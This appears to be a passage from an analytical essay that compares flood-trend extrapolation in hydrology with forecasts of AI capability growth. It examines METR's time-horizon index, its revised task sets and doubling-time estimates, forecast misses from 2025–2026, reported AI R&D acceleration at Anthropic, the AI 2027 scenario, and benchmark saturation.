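Extending only half of the estimated slope, the compromise that worked for moderate flood trends, gives a forecast of 2.7 times the present rate. That forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7 if growth continues, and too high by a factor of 2.7 if the rate stays where it is or 5.4 if it falls by half.

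Because hydrologists have data on many rivers, they could also estimate the effect of hard surfaces on floods by comparing basins that urbanised at different times and by different amounts. A single worldwide series of AI incidents does not allow this comparison, but separate series for industries, companies or types of system might. Driverless cars are a promising place to start because the number of miles driven is known. If the estimated link between capability and incidents were similar for companies that introduced better systems at different times, a modeller would have more reason to trust it than an estimate from eight quarters of totals.

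## How extrapolated AI capability trends have fared

A modeller who assumes a constant link between capability and harm still has to forecast capability. Researchers usually fit a trend to a few years of test results and extend it, the practice Koutsoyiannis and Montanari criticised in flood studies. Several such forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 have now reached their target dates.

### Capability in hours of human work

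The best-known capability index comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and, for most of them, pays skilled people to do the task so that it knows how long a person needs. An AI system then attempts every task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time t, the chance that the AI succeeds is

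p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time. The parameter β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour. Both figures measure how long the task would take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

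METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of h against the release dates of the leading models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced the index, found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. It added that growth might have sped up since 2024.

METR prefers an exponential trend to a logistic one, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

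### One record, several growth rates

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and refitted the trend. The last column of the table gives the one-year growth implied by each new rate.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
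| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of starting year matters more than the change of tasks. Over two years, the trend fitted to the longest window gives 13-fold growth, and the trend fitted to the shortest gives about 300-fold. Starting from 12 hours, the first would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, and the second would reach tasks that take nearly two years.

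Random variation in the choice of tasks does not explain the gap. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days on the new tasks since 2023, compared with 162 to 223 days on the old tasks over the whole series. Either growth sped up or the meaning of the units changed.

Some evidence suggests that the units did change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2023 and early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so the shorter windows start inside this easier range.

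That can account for only part of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, which was already past the easy stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Those two points give a doubling time of about 113 days, still much shorter than 196 days.

The same data leave little room for a constant. For the window since 2023, the slope is 2.8 doublings a year, and the interval implies a standard error of about 0.3. The earlier flood arithmetic favoured ignoring a trend only when its slope was below one standard error. The flood example had a slope of two standard errors, and this one has more than nine. (The interval covers only the choice of tasks and the luck of each run, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be many times larger to rescue the constant.)

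### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. If the cut had grown steadily from zero to 20% across models released over two years, the correction would have lengthened the doubling time by only three or four days.

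Other choices move the level further. METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 without the publicly available tasks, and to 9 hours if the model is assumed never to have failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The second result is perverse, because better performance lowers the score. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

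METR also compared ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The most accurate version used the same β for every AI system. Estimating a separate β for each system added more noise than information, so the index itself provides an example of the critics' third premise. The test held back tasks rather than later dates, though, so it does not show which trend forecasts best.

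In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for one without more data from METR.

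So the doubling time survives most objections to the measurements, provided that one has already settled on a window.

### Forecasts made before the results

When the 2025 paper appeared, a reader could have made three forecasts for the next nine months. Assuming no change gave a growth factor of 1, extending the 207-day doubling time gave 2.5, and assuming the suspected acceleration meant a doubling every four months gave 4.8. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors put the actual growth at about sixfold. The no-change forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 6, the 207-day forecast by about 2.4 and the four-month forecast by about 1.3.

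*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes a similar miss. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The longest measured so far was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast "much too conservative".

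One model is weak evidence, however. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimate of 5.3 hours. Starting from that estimate, the slow trend predicted 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and the fast trend nearly 10. The interval contains both predictions, and even the constant forecast of 5.3 hours falls at its lower end.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Newer models then performed above both trends.

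Fitting a trend to a long period of data also gave a poor forecast for a narrower skill, solving problems without writing out intermediate reasoning. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast a time horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 figure.

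In all these cases the constant forecast did worst, and the trend fitted to the long window rose too slowly. In the rainfall tests, by contrast, a line fitted to the latest 30 years was the worst of the four forecasts. But the AI forecasts all cover roughly the same period, from early 2025 to late 2026, when growth happened to speed up. They are therefore close to a single test, just as the ninety overlapping rainfall forecasts contained only four separate ones. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that missed badly than about one that was roughly right.

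### A break in October 2025

The newest dispute is about whether the trend has steepened again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR researchers spent at the company. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models, including three that were not public, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's range for the increase is 1.3 to 3 times.

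The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and an unchanged rate otherwise. The unreleased models make the steeper line convincing.

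A hydrologist would be wary of a break that the analysts located by looking at the plot. Koutsoyiannis raised this objection to the falling stretch of the Boeoticos Kephisos record, and here only one year of data lies beyond the break. But METR does not rely on the plot alone. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and critics of fitted trends ask for a cause of this kind. Outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

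OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Both numbers appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

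Naam's rule of thumb is that each doubling of the 80% horizon, a measure of task length, has come with a gain of about five points. At 14 points a year the horizon grows sevenfold in a year, and at 16.4 points nearly tenfold. If Epoch's rate rose by a factor of 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the horizon would grow about 40-fold in a year. In a risk model indexed to capability, disagreement about one year's slope would lead to different estimates of harm.

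### The AI 2027 scenario and real research tasks

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress. In it, AI systems take over AI research and their capabilities explode during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved to slower forecasts. By November 2026, Kokotajlo was saying that the explosion would come in 2027 "after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

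The scenario's accuracy depends on which prediction is checked. Zvi judges that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. On task length, the scenario was far too fast. Naam reports that its fast coding version had AI systems, by late 2026, completing tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates from Anthropic's own index that the best available models manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, whereas two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours.

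Naam's main complaint is that the original scenario overstated the length of real work tasks that AI agents can complete, by his reckoning by more than a hundred times. Google and OpenAI have published how often their agents finish research tasks that employees give them. After Naam's allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adds that the scenario had predicted some gap between benchmarks and real work.

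OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of the growth rate. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons in the table come from placing each group at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through each month's two points. The last two columns project the March horizon forward at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times.

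| | March 2026 | October 2026 | October if doubling every 196 days | October if doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 27 minutes | 68 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the slow trend is the closest forecast, and a constant forecast is too low by a factor of 2.6. At 80%, the constant, which is the hydrologists' default, is the best of the three. This is the only case here in which the default does best, and people who rely on an AI system, for good or harmful purposes, might care most about this kind of reliability.

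The result is fragile because the 80% figures extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was drawn through, and each curve has only two points. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam, using more of the data, also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicts.

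### When the index reaches its ceiling

METR's task set has too few difficult tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded set "nearly saturated". None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours therefore cannot be scored on the task set she had in mind.

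Saturation can make forecasts of either slow or fast progress look better than they are. If the true horizon went from 16 hours to 60 and the index could not measure the difference, a forecast of no change would look perfect. Estimates also become erratic near the ceiling, and one lucky model can steepen a trend fitted over a short period. Tasks were also scarce at shorter lengths. Much of the progress in 2025 was between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of that length in the old set.

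Harder tasks raise a benchmark's ceiling but change its scale. When METR moved to a new task set in January 2026, it lowered its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of a three-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, would have been wrong on the old tasks but right on the new ones. METR attributes the shorter doubling times on the new set to these lower early estimates and higher later ones. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the oldest part of the series still uses the old scale.

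METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, says that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth is still exponential on tasks a computer can check, but that the models are weaker where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to checkable tasks is weak evidence of how fast the models will improve at that kind of work, and there are not yet enough results over time to fit a separate trend for it.
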